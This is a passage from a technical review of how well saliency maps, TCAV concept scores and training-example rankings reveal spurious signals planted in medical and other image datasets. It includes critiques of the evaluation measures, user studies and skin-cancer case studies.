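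This is better ground truth than accuracy without captions, because it also detects a network that can classify images without the signal but relies on the signal whenever it is present. Like accuracy, it detects only changes in the predicted class, so a normal network may still respond slightly to the tag. The network may also depend on some other spurious signal, since Adebayo and colleagues ruled out only the three they had planted.

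### Three measures

Let $E_{\text{spu}}(x)$ and $E_{\text{norm}}(x)$ be the explanations of a spurious and a normal network for picture $x$. Let $g$ be the ideal explanation of a spurious network, which highlights the signal and nothing else, and let $S$ be a measure of similarity. Adebayo and colleagues define

$$\text{K-SSD} = S\big(E_{\text{spu}}(x^+),\, g\big)$$

$$\text{CCM} = S\big(E_{\text{spu}}(x),\, E_{\text{norm}}(x)\big)$$

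$$\text{FAM} = S\big(E_{\text{norm}}(x^+),\, E_{\text{spu}}(x^+)\big)$$

K-SSD stands for known spurious signal detection, and a good method should score high on it. CCM, the cause-for-concern measure, covers the case where an analyst doesn't know about the signal and looks only at pictures without it. If CCM is high, the spurious network's explanations look like a normal network's and give no warning. If FAM, the false alarm measure, is high, a normal network appears to depend on the signal. A variant, FAM-GT, compares the normal network's explanation with $g$ directly.

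For saliency maps, $S$ is the structural similarity index. Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the hand X-rays.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
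| Tag, FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, K-SSD | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, CCM | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, FAM | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

They conclude that the maps can reveal a known tag but not a known blur, and also tend to highlight a tag the network ignores. I think even the result for the known tag is weaker than it looks. The difference between K-SSD and FAM-GT works like a model contrast score, comparing how tag-like the maps are for a network that relies on the tag and for one that doesn't. For the plain gradient, the difference is only 0.65 − 0.56 = 0.09. In the dog task it is negative, at 0.71 − 0.76 = −0.05, so the normal network's maps were closer to the ideal explanation of a spurious network than the spurious network's maps were.

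The CCM results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues take them to show that the maps give no warning of an unknown tag. But three of the four methods have values between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on their own scale, so the maps of the two kinds of network did differ on clean pictures. Adebayo and colleagues don't compare two normal networks with each other. If the maps from two normal networks also have a similarity of about 0.37, the difference reflects ordinary variation between training runs. They trained five networks of each kind with different random seeds, so they could have checked this. Even if the difference is real, an analyst with a single network has no normal network to compare it with.

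### The same measures for concepts and training pictures

For TCAV, Adebayo and colleagues had a radiologist mark regions that a radiologist would look at, such as the finger joints, the wrist and the lower ends of the forearm bones, and used these as concepts. For the dogs, they used properties such as floppy ears and coat colour. They also tested the planted signals as concepts.

When the researchers tested for each signal by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but did poorly on the blur. To simulate an analyst who didn't know about the signal, they compared only the scores of ordinary concepts, such as joints and wrists. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. It showed no significant difference between spurious and normal networks for any of the three signals, so an analyst who tested only ordinary concepts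 would not have noticed them.

A count of signs would be expected to give this result, because it could be the same in both networks even if the spurious one responded far less to the wrist. A measure that keeps the sizes of the sensitivities might have shown a difference. The test may also have lacked power. With six concepts and one score per concept in each network, it can reach significance only if the two sets of scores hardly overlap. Repeated CAVs would provide more scores, but they would all describe the same networks.

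Adebayo and colleagues also report that TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. I would put less weight on this because their use of the test doesn't match their definitions. K-SSD is supposed to measure similarity to the ideal explanation, so a significant difference should count as a failure, but they count it as a success. They probably compared the signal's scores in the two kinds of network instead. For FAM, they treat the lack of a significant difference between spurious and normal networks as a good result, though by their definition it would be a bad one. A separate comparison of means supports their conclusion, but the coloured bars showed that TCAV can rate a concept as significant in a network that ignores it. However, that network was trained on pictures that all contained colour, whereas the normal networks here presumably trained on clean pictures, so they were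 less likely to encode the tag.

The third kind of explanation ranks training pictures by their influence, an estimate of how much the network's error on a test picture would change if that training picture counted for more. When the test picture had a signal, more of the top-ranked training pictures also had it if the network was spurious. This revealed all three signals, including the blur, but only to someone who chose a test picture with the signal. For spurious networks, more of the top-ranked pictures also came from the test picture's own class. Users normally take that as a good sign, so the ranking could make them trust a spurious network more.

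### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Participants in the user study rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons. They saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training pictures, or only the classifier's predictions. Adebayo and colleagues warned one randomly chosen group that there might be spurious signals and did not warn the other. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. The table gives the median ratings.

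| Explanation | Not told: normal network | Not told: spurious network | Told: normal network | Told: spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the participants who knew about possible spurious signals and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious network, meaning their median response was below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV is the only one of the methods that works, and only when the signal is visible and people know what to look for.

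Participants in the 2018 study of saliency maps never saw TCAV scores, so this result is the first direct evidence in this report that such scores can help people. The median rating was two points lower than in the group without explanations, which is a fairly large gap. But the medians are coarse, and they can evidently move by a point for reasons unrelated to explanations. Participants who knew about possible signals but saw only predictions gave the spurious network a median rating of 4 and the normal one a 3.

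With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the uninformed participants' median rating fell from 4 for the normal network to 3 for the spurious one, while it stayed at 4 without explanations. The paper marks these lower ratings as statistically significant. The participants didn't reject the spurious network, but "ineffective" is too strong a word for this part of the result. However, if the TCAV charts they saw included a bar for the planted signal, the charts partly gave away the answer. Someone who didn't know about the signal would have had no reason to collect the examples needed to produce that bar.

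Warning people about spurious signals could by itself make them more suspicious of a normal network. With the warning, the median for the normal network fell from 4 to 3 both with TCAV and with no explanation, but it did not fall with SmoothGrad.

An analyst has to suspect a signal before testing for it with either TCAV or the spurious score. If the analyst can paste the signal into a picture, as with the tag, the spurious score is the better tool because it directly measures how adding the signal to clean X-rays affects the prediction. TCAV is more useful when the analyst has examples of the signal but can't easily add or remove it, as with the style of a particular scanner.

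### A reply that replaces the person with a classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asked whether the explanations contain information about unknown signals but people fail to use it. They trained a classifier to predict from a single explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal network. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations of networks it wasn't trained on. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it was always right.

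The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the explanations of spurious and normal networks are. If they follow the same distribution, the divergence is 0 and the classifier can only guess. If they never overlap, it is 1 and the loss is zero. In practice the classifiers were often not good enough for this equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

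They used two datasets of simple computer-drawn shapes and planted a spurious signal in the images, which was either a small square, a stripe, or noise across the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks and kept 30 of each for the final test. They made the maps with integrated gradients. The concept method, concept model extraction (CME), predicts concept values from a network's activations. They did not test TCAV.

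| Shapes and signal | Maps | Training pictures | Concepts | Concepts, marked class without the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

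Every overall score is above 0.5. The network could be identified from the 3dshapes maps almost every time, even on pictures from unrelated classes without the signal, where Cardozo and colleagues could see no difference. Concepts did worst in five of the six rows. They worked mainly on pictures that contained the signal, and the last column shows how little they helped without it.

CME measures what a network encodes rather than what it uses, so these results are weak evidence about TCAV scores. Cardozo and colleagues also expected CME to pick up the signal itself as a concept in the spurious networks. If the signal was on the list of concepts, someone had already named it, so the concept results don't fully represent cases where the signal is unknown.

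They make a good case against the earlier measures. They gave K-SSD and CCM saliency maps made of pure random noise, and the maps scored 0.97 and 1.00, about the same as ideal maps. The classifier's accuracy on the same noise was 0.51, as it should be. The weight tests showed that structural similarity can also be very low for noise, so the high values here are probably due to the maps' low contrast. When contrast is low, the constant $C$ in the formula outweighs the variances and pushes the result towards 1. The three older measures also use different scales for different kinds of explanation, so we can't use them to tell whether maps or concepts contain more information.

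The two papers largely agree on the facts but disagree on what counts as detection. Adebayo and colleagues found that people who don't know about a signal fail to reject a network that depends on it. Cardozo and colleagues accept that the information is often invisible to people, and show that a trained classifier can find it. But the classifier learned from 140 networks with known answers, half of which depended on exactly the signal it later had to detect. An analyst with a single suspicious network has no such collection, and would have to know the signal already to build one. I therefore wouldn't call the signal unknown in these experiments. Training the classifier on networks that depend on stripes and testing it on networks that depend on squares would come much closer to testing whether it can detect an unknown signal.

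### Letting the method propose the concepts

Adebayo and colleagues tried the first step of ACE, a method that finds concepts so that nobody has to name them. ACE cuts pictures into segments and uses groups of similar segments as concepts for TCAV. The tag came out as its own segment in only 25 per cent of the pictures, and segmentation didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

Later methods look inside the network instead. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) starts from a map that highlights a band across the middle of a picture, identifies the filters responsible, and finds that they respond to a watermark shared by several classes. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders may still be useful for discovering unknown concepts, including spurious correlations, despite poor results on known ones.

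Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, come closest to repeating the 2022 task with discovered concepts. They planted a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view in skin photographs, a timestamp in pictures of the gut, extra brightness in chest X-rays, and static in one channel of heart recordings. Each signal appeared only in examples of one class. They grouped either the examples or the network's neurons by how the network used them, and looked for groups that stood apart from the rest.

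Pahde and colleagues found every planted signal, but no single method found them all. The brightness signal was hard to see among the neurons but easy to see when they grouped the X-rays. The timestamp and the static were so dominant that they didn't clearly show up as outliers, and a method that describes the network's typical strategies was more useful for these. The brightness result is encouraging because brightness is a diffuse signal, like the blur that TCAV and the maps failed to reveal in 2022. But Pahde and colleagues knew what they had planted. A person who doesn't know has to look through all the unusual groups and decide which are spurious, and some will be rare but medically valid.

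Two methods from 2026 try to automate part of that decision. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers. For each candidate feature, it takes training texts that contain the feature but don't have the label that usually goes with it. It then checks whether the classifier gives that usual label to these texts more often than to texts without the feature. Suppose texts containing "refund" are usually complaints. If the classifier labels 30 per cent of the friendly texts containing "refund" as complaints, but only 10 per cent of the comparison texts, *UNMASK* keeps "refund" as a candidate. Texts containing "refund" might just be harder to classify, so the method then tests the remaining candidates on counterfactual texts.

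*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) flags a feature in an image network if the network relies on it strongly for a class but it rarely occurs with that class in unbiased data. The method needs data without the planted link. If every available pre-puberty X-ray has the planted tag, the tag will look like a normal part of the class.

A person usually has to recognise the problem. In the user study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants marked suspicious concepts after reading that such models learn shortcuts, such as relying on the snow behind wolves. This made them similar to the informed group in the 2022 study. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested something closer to the uninformed case. They cite the 2022 study as evidence that concept explanations help people detect biases, but it found this only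 for informed participants.

The study's 59 participants rated a simulated system that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. To explain each decision, the system showed five other pictures that it supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, this meant the system was using the background. Participants gave these cases an average rating of 55.0 out of 100, compared with 53.6 when the backgrounds varied, and the difference was not significant. Only 5 of the 59 clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred the same background every time. When the pictures didn't match in the person's distance from the tracks, which does matter for danger, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, even though one would expect matching backgrounds and varying distances from a network that had learned a shortcut.

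An instruction video had warned participants that explanations can be too similar to the original picture, which may be a sign of poor robustness, but it didn't tell them to watch the background. They were not railway experts, and they rated how well the system had done its job, which isn't quite the same as judging what it relied on. Still, a repeated background is much easier to notice than, for example, a tendency to show only pictures taken in sunny weather.

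## From planted concepts to natural ones

In most of these experiments, the network learned from pictures or texts containing a planted concept, such as a caption, a pasted dog or a hospital tag. An auditor usually works with a network trained on ordinary photographs or patients' scans, and needs to know whether a method that works on planted concepts will also work on natural ones. Yang and Kim address this question for BAM, their benchmark of objects pasted into scenes, with an argument that has two premises.

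1. BAM is a simpler and easier test than natural images.
2. A method that fails an easier test will probably fail harder ones.

If both are true, failing BAM also counts against a method on natural images. Passing doesn't count in its favor in the same way, and Yang and Kim say there is "no guarantee" that a method that does well on BAM will be correct on real images.

Failing a planted test is stronger evidence about a method than passing one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose half of all methods work on natural photographs. The working methods pass the planted test 95 per cent of the time, and the others pass 60 per cent of the time because the test is easy. A method that fails has only an 11 per cent chance of working on photographs. A method that passes has a 61 per cent chance, not much higher than the initial 50 per cent.

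### Easy or merely unusual

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because a planted concept can be unusual without being easy. Suppose half of all methods work on photographs, and the test is so artificial that these methods fail it 30 per cent of the time and the rest fail it 40 per cent of the time. A method that fails the test still has a 43 per cent chance of working on photographs, so the failure is only weak evidence against it.

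Nicolson and colleagues found that in computer-drawn pictures of shapes in only three colours, the vectors for red, green and blue pointed partly away from each other, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". The effect was weaker with six colours, which fits the geometry, since three vectors spread as evenly as possible have pairwise cosines of −0.5, and six have −0.2. They doubt that natural photographs would produce groups of opposed vectors like these, because natural concepts rarely divide up so neatly. A method that fails only because "red" also means "not blue" might therefore work on photographs.

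Whether a failure found with planted concepts also occurs with natural ones depends on its cause. For example, the flips between 0 and 1 in TCAV scores come from counting signs, so they can occur with any data. Wenkmann and Garreau studied the variability of TCAV on images, tables, text and multimodal data.

### How planted concepts differ from natural ones

Planted concepts are often statistically independent of everything else in the picture. BAM's dogs, for example, appear equally often in every scene. Natural concepts tend to occur together. Nicolson and colleagues found that, in a network trained on ordinary photographs, the vectors most similar to the one for "sidewalk" were those for bicycles, roads and hedges. Many of their example pictures of hedges also showed a path or a road. As *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out, a concept's score then includes the contributions of the concepts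 that occur with it. Tests that use independent concepts lack this source of false positives, so they make a method look better than it is. Planted spurious signals make a method look worse than it is, because a tag that appears on every picture of one class and on no others follows its class more closely than most natural concepts do, and is therefore unusually hard to separate from it.

Planted concepts also tend to be easy for a linear classifier to detect. Colour in the bars was perfectly separable, while some medical concepts are barely detectable. A clear concept gives a more precise vector, which makes a method less likely to miss a concept that the network uses, so a test with very clear concepts may understate how often the method misses one. More precise vectors can also produce more false positives, so the same test may overstate the false positive rate. For the same reason, a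 low false positive rate in an untrained network may not carry over to a trained one.

The third difference is that experimenters know in advance which concept to test, and they can produce as many clean examples of it as they like from the same process that produced the training data. An auditor has to guess the concept and collect examples from elsewhere, often relying on somebody else's labels. This difference favours the method in nearly every planted test.

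### Shapes with a known rule

Nicolson and colleagues generated their pictures of coloured shapes with Elements, a program that lets the experimenter decide which colours, shapes and textures can occur together. Each picture contains four shapes, which also vary in size, brightness and position.

Each combination of two or three properties, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares", defines a class. The simple version has three colours, four shapes and three textures, which gives 33 pairs and 36 triples, or 69 classes. A picture belongs to every class for which it contains a matching shape. The properties must belong to the same shape, so a network can't recognise striped triangles just by finding stripes in one place and a triangle in another. On the standard version, which has more colours and shapes, a small network classified new pictures with 99.98 per cent accuracy. Nicolson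 and colleagues take this accuracy as evidence that the network uses each concept as the class definitions require.

They then varied how strongly red and triangles were correlated. In the first version, all combinations were equally common, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. In the second, only triangles could be red, though triangles could also be green or blue, and the vectors had a small positive similarity. In the third, every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle, and the vectors were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

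For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores across several layers when the combinations were equally common. When only triangles could be red, red also had a high score. Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading. They think the network is unlikely to have used red, because it recognised all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles.

This doesn't follow, because every red shape in that version was a triangle. A network could look for stripes on a shape that is either triangular or red without ever making a mistake. It would recognise blue striped triangles by their shape and red ones by both properties. The same redundancy made accuracy a weak check in the caption experiment. The high score for red may be a false positive, or the network may have used red.

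They could have settled the matter by redrawing red striped triangles in blue and checking whether the network's score for the class fell, as in the experiments with coloured bars. The new pictures would not have been unusual, because the training data included blue triangles. They would also have been quick to make, since Elements draws a picture in 0.004 seconds.

Elements also allows a comparison between drawn shapes and photographs. For "solid red squares", the TCAV score suggested that crosses had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. A cross can't be a square, so the positive score is hard to reconcile with the definition of the class. To find out how common such contradictions are, Nicolson and colleagues calculated

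$$S = |2(q - 0.5)|$$

where $q$ is the share of layers at which a concept's TCAV score is above the average for random vectors. If all layers agree on the direction, $S$ is 1, and if they split evenly, it is 0.

| | Elements | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Average $S$ | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs with $S$ below 0.5 | 23% | 14% |

Both averages are far above 0.27, the value expected from tossing a coin at each of eight layers. But contradictions also occurred in the network for photographs, though somewhat less often, so this weakness carried over. The gap between 23 and 14 per cent means little, because the photographs covered only six classes and sixteen concepts, and the two networks differ in many other ways.

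Some disagreement between layers is unavoidable. Many networks replace negative activations with zero between layers. If one picture has an activation of −1 and another has an activation of 1, adding 0.5 to both changes nothing in the next layer for the first picture and adds 0.5 for the second, so no single change at the later layer can have the same effect on both. Nicolson and colleagues prove that two vectors at different layers can be equivalent for all inputs only if the function between the layers is linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly along the first vector. They therefore recommend computing vectors at several layers.

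### A second look at skin cancer

To show how their checks work in practice, Nicolson and colleagues chose a 2023 skin-cancer study by Yan and colleagues, which used concept vectors at a single layer. The study's data were not public, so Nicolson and colleagues trained their own network to recognise melanoma on a public collection of skin photographs. They also computed TCAV scores, which the original study had not done. Their results are therefore about the general procedure rather than the original network.

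They tested twelve medical concepts that experts had labelled, such as regular and irregular streaks, and three possible confounders that they labelled themselves. The confounders were dark corners, dark borders and rulers. For each concept they checked four things:

- how accurately the linear classifier recognised the concept in new pictures
- whether the TCAV scores agreed across layers
- whether related concepts had the similarities one would expect
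- which parts of the picture contributed most to the vector

In the first check, the classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate with random skin pictures as negative examples. Nicolson and colleagues then switched to pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature altogether, such as lesions without any streaks. This raised the accuracy to between 60 and 75 per cent, compared with 80 to 90 per cent for the confounders.

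The TCAV scores looked reassuring despite the poor accuracy. Many agreed across layers, and they were similar with both sets of negative examples. The irregular versions of the medical concepts had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, while the confounders' scores were often not significant. From these scores alone, an analyst could have concluded that the network relies on much the same concepts as an expert.

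The similarities between the vectors undermine that conclusion. With the "absent" pictures as negative examples, the vector for regular vascular structures (visible blood vessels) had a similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular vascular structures, and zero or negative similarity with every other concept's vector. Concepts with opposite meanings were often each other's closest match. This pattern disappeared with random negative examples, so Nicolson and colleagues suspect that it came from using the same negative pictures for both concepts.

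A small example shows how this can reverse an explanation. Suppose the first of two activations measures how visible the blood vessels are and the second how regular they are. The averages are $(2, 1)$ for regular vessels, $(2, -1)$ for irregular ones and $(0, 0)$ for lesions without visible vessels. If the analyst subtracts the average for absent vessels, the two vectors are $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, with a cosine of 0.6. Now suppose the network computes its melanoma score with the weights $(1, -1)$, so regular vessels count as less dangerous than irregular ones. Without scaling the vectors to length one, the sensitivities are

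$$2 - 1 = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 + 1 = 3$$

Both sensitivities are positive, so both concepts get a TCAV score of 1, and regularity appears to be a sign of melanoma. If the analyst uses irregular vessels as the negative examples instead, the vector for regular vessels is $(0, 2)$, its sensitivity is −2 and its TCAV score is 0. The positive examples and the network are the same in both cases, but the first vector represents "regular vessels rather than none" and the second represents "regular vessels rather than irregular ones".

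Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical vectors can produce meaningful TCAV scores. This is reasonable for the vectors trained with random negatives, some of which did no better than guessing. The main problem with the other set may be how its vectors are named. Regular and irregular streaks are both streaks, so their vectors should be similar when the negatives are lesions without streaks. An analyst could still use such a vector to ask about the presence of streaks, but should not use it to ask about their regularity. Nicolson and colleagues did not try the opposite concept as the negative set, such as irregular streaks for the regular streaks vector.

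The confounders had better vectors, but their results were still unclear. The vector for dark borders depended mainly on the top of the picture. When Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the example pictures, the classifiers became more accurate and more of the TCAV scores became significant. The ruler then appeared to raise the melanoma score at one layer and lower it at another, although classifier accuracy at the two layers differed by less than one percentage point. There was weak evidence that the network responded to dark corners.

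No one knows which of these scores are right, because the study has no independent measurement of what the network uses. For dark corners, at least, that measurement would have been easy to make by blacking out the corners of clean photographs and seeing how the melanoma score changed.

### Stable scores on unfamiliar pictures

The medical scores in that study agreed across layers even though the vectors were unreliable, so the agreement did not show that the scores were correct. Some researchers nevertheless treat stability as a goal in itself. *GCAV* (2025), for example, combines information from different layers and presents steadier scores across them as an improvement. But scores could also be steady if the vectors pointed towards grass instead of stripes at every layer.

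*Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores* (Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues, 2025) draws a more practical conclusion from stable scores. The researchers trained 16 types of network on each of three collections of skin photographs, 48 networks in all. The collections differ in technical ways, such as the cameras used. Classifiers often become much less accurate on pictures from a different source, and the researchers tested whether TCAV scores change too.

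They combined the TCAV scores into "concept detection scores." A concept that indicates melanoma should score high for melanoma and low for benign moles, so they subtracted the scores that should be low from 1 before averaging. For example, if irregular streaks score 0.9 for melanoma and 0.2 for benign moles, the averages use 0.9 and 0.8. An average of 1 would mean that TCAV agreed completely with the dermatologists' checklist.

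The scores hardly depended on which collection the test pictures came from. For a typical network, the highest and lowest scores across the collections differed by 0.01 to 0.03, and the largest difference for any network was 0.24. Schwinghammer and colleagues conclude that analysts can use TCAV across these collections without special precautions.

However, the study's design made stable scores likely. For each network, the vectors came from a single collection with concept labels and were reused for all the test pictures, so changing the pictures could affect only the gradients. The study also placed the vectors immediately after the last convolutional layer, where little of the network remains. If the rest of the network were linear, the gradients would be the same for every picture, and the TCAV scores could not change. Nicolson and colleagues deliberately avoided such layers. The small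 differences in the 2025 results suggest that these networks were not fully linear above the vectors, but they may have been close.

The experiment also kept the concept examples constant, although *ICON decomposition* notes that small changes to them can shift the scores a lot. A harder test would train new vectors on concept examples from each hospital, but the three collections have no concept labels.

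For the same reason, the study could not check whether the concepts were present in the test pictures, let alone whether the networks used them. If a network ignored streaks, but the vector for irregular streaks pointed slightly towards some other sign of melanoma, the concept could still score close to 1 in every collection. That score would be wrong even though it was stable and agreed with medical knowledge.

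### Comparing explanations with what people see

Human annotations provide something to compare explanations with when nobody has planted a concept. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used about 11,800 bird photographs of 200 species, with labels for 112 concepts such as "white throat". They tested a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which calculates a value $u_j$ for each concept from its CAV and then predicts the species from these values alone. Concept $j$ contributes

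$$\theta_{jk}\,u_j$$

to the score for species $k$, where $\theta_{jk}$ is a learned weight. The study ranked the concepts for each photograph and checked whether the top ones were really there. The table gives the results for correctly classified photographs.

| Ranking by | Top concept present | Top five present, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Concept value | 85.4% | 80.7% |
| Weight | 48.5% | 44.8% |
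| Weight times value | 55.4% | 45.8% |

Aysel and colleagues emphasise the last row because it reflects each concept's influence on the prediction. In one case, the most important concept for a picture of an American redstart was "white throat", although the bird's throat was black.

A concept can also matter because it is absent. If "white throat" has a weight of −2 for redstarts and a value of −1.5 in this picture, its contribution is +3. The lack of a white throat would then count as evidence for a redstart, which is sensible. This could explain part of the drop from 85.4 to 55.4 per cent. Counting only contributions from positive values would show how much of the drop remains.

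The benchmark doesn't test whether the model uses the concepts. The contributions add up to the species score, apart from a constant, so they are exact for this model. The concept names may be wrong, though. If the value for "white throat" tracks a pale belly, the explanation gives the right number under the wrong name. Comparing explanations with human labels can expose this error, but it can also penalise a correct explanation. If a network recognises pelicans by the water around them, an explanation that cites water is faithful, even though it doesn't match the labels of an annotator who described only the bird.

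The study also tested whether concepts appeared in the right place, by checking whether the most active part of each concept's heat map contained the centre of the relevant body part. For the top concept, it did so 13.3 per cent of the time when the active part covered a twelfth of the picture, and 59.0 per cent when it covered half. Regions placed at random would average about 8 and 50 per cent, so the maps were only slightly better than chance. In one example, the map for "grey leg" covered the whole bird. Birds with grey legs tend to share other features too, and training a vector on labels for whole pictures does nothing to favour the legs over those features.

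Aysel and colleagues describe their measures as sanity checks on whether a model identifies concepts correctly, not on how useful an explanation is. An experimenter could use a planted dataset to separate the two kinds of error. Elements includes the properties and position of every shape, and its pictures are easy to redraw, so the experimenter could check on the same picture whether a concept is present, whether the vector responds to it, and whether the network uses it.
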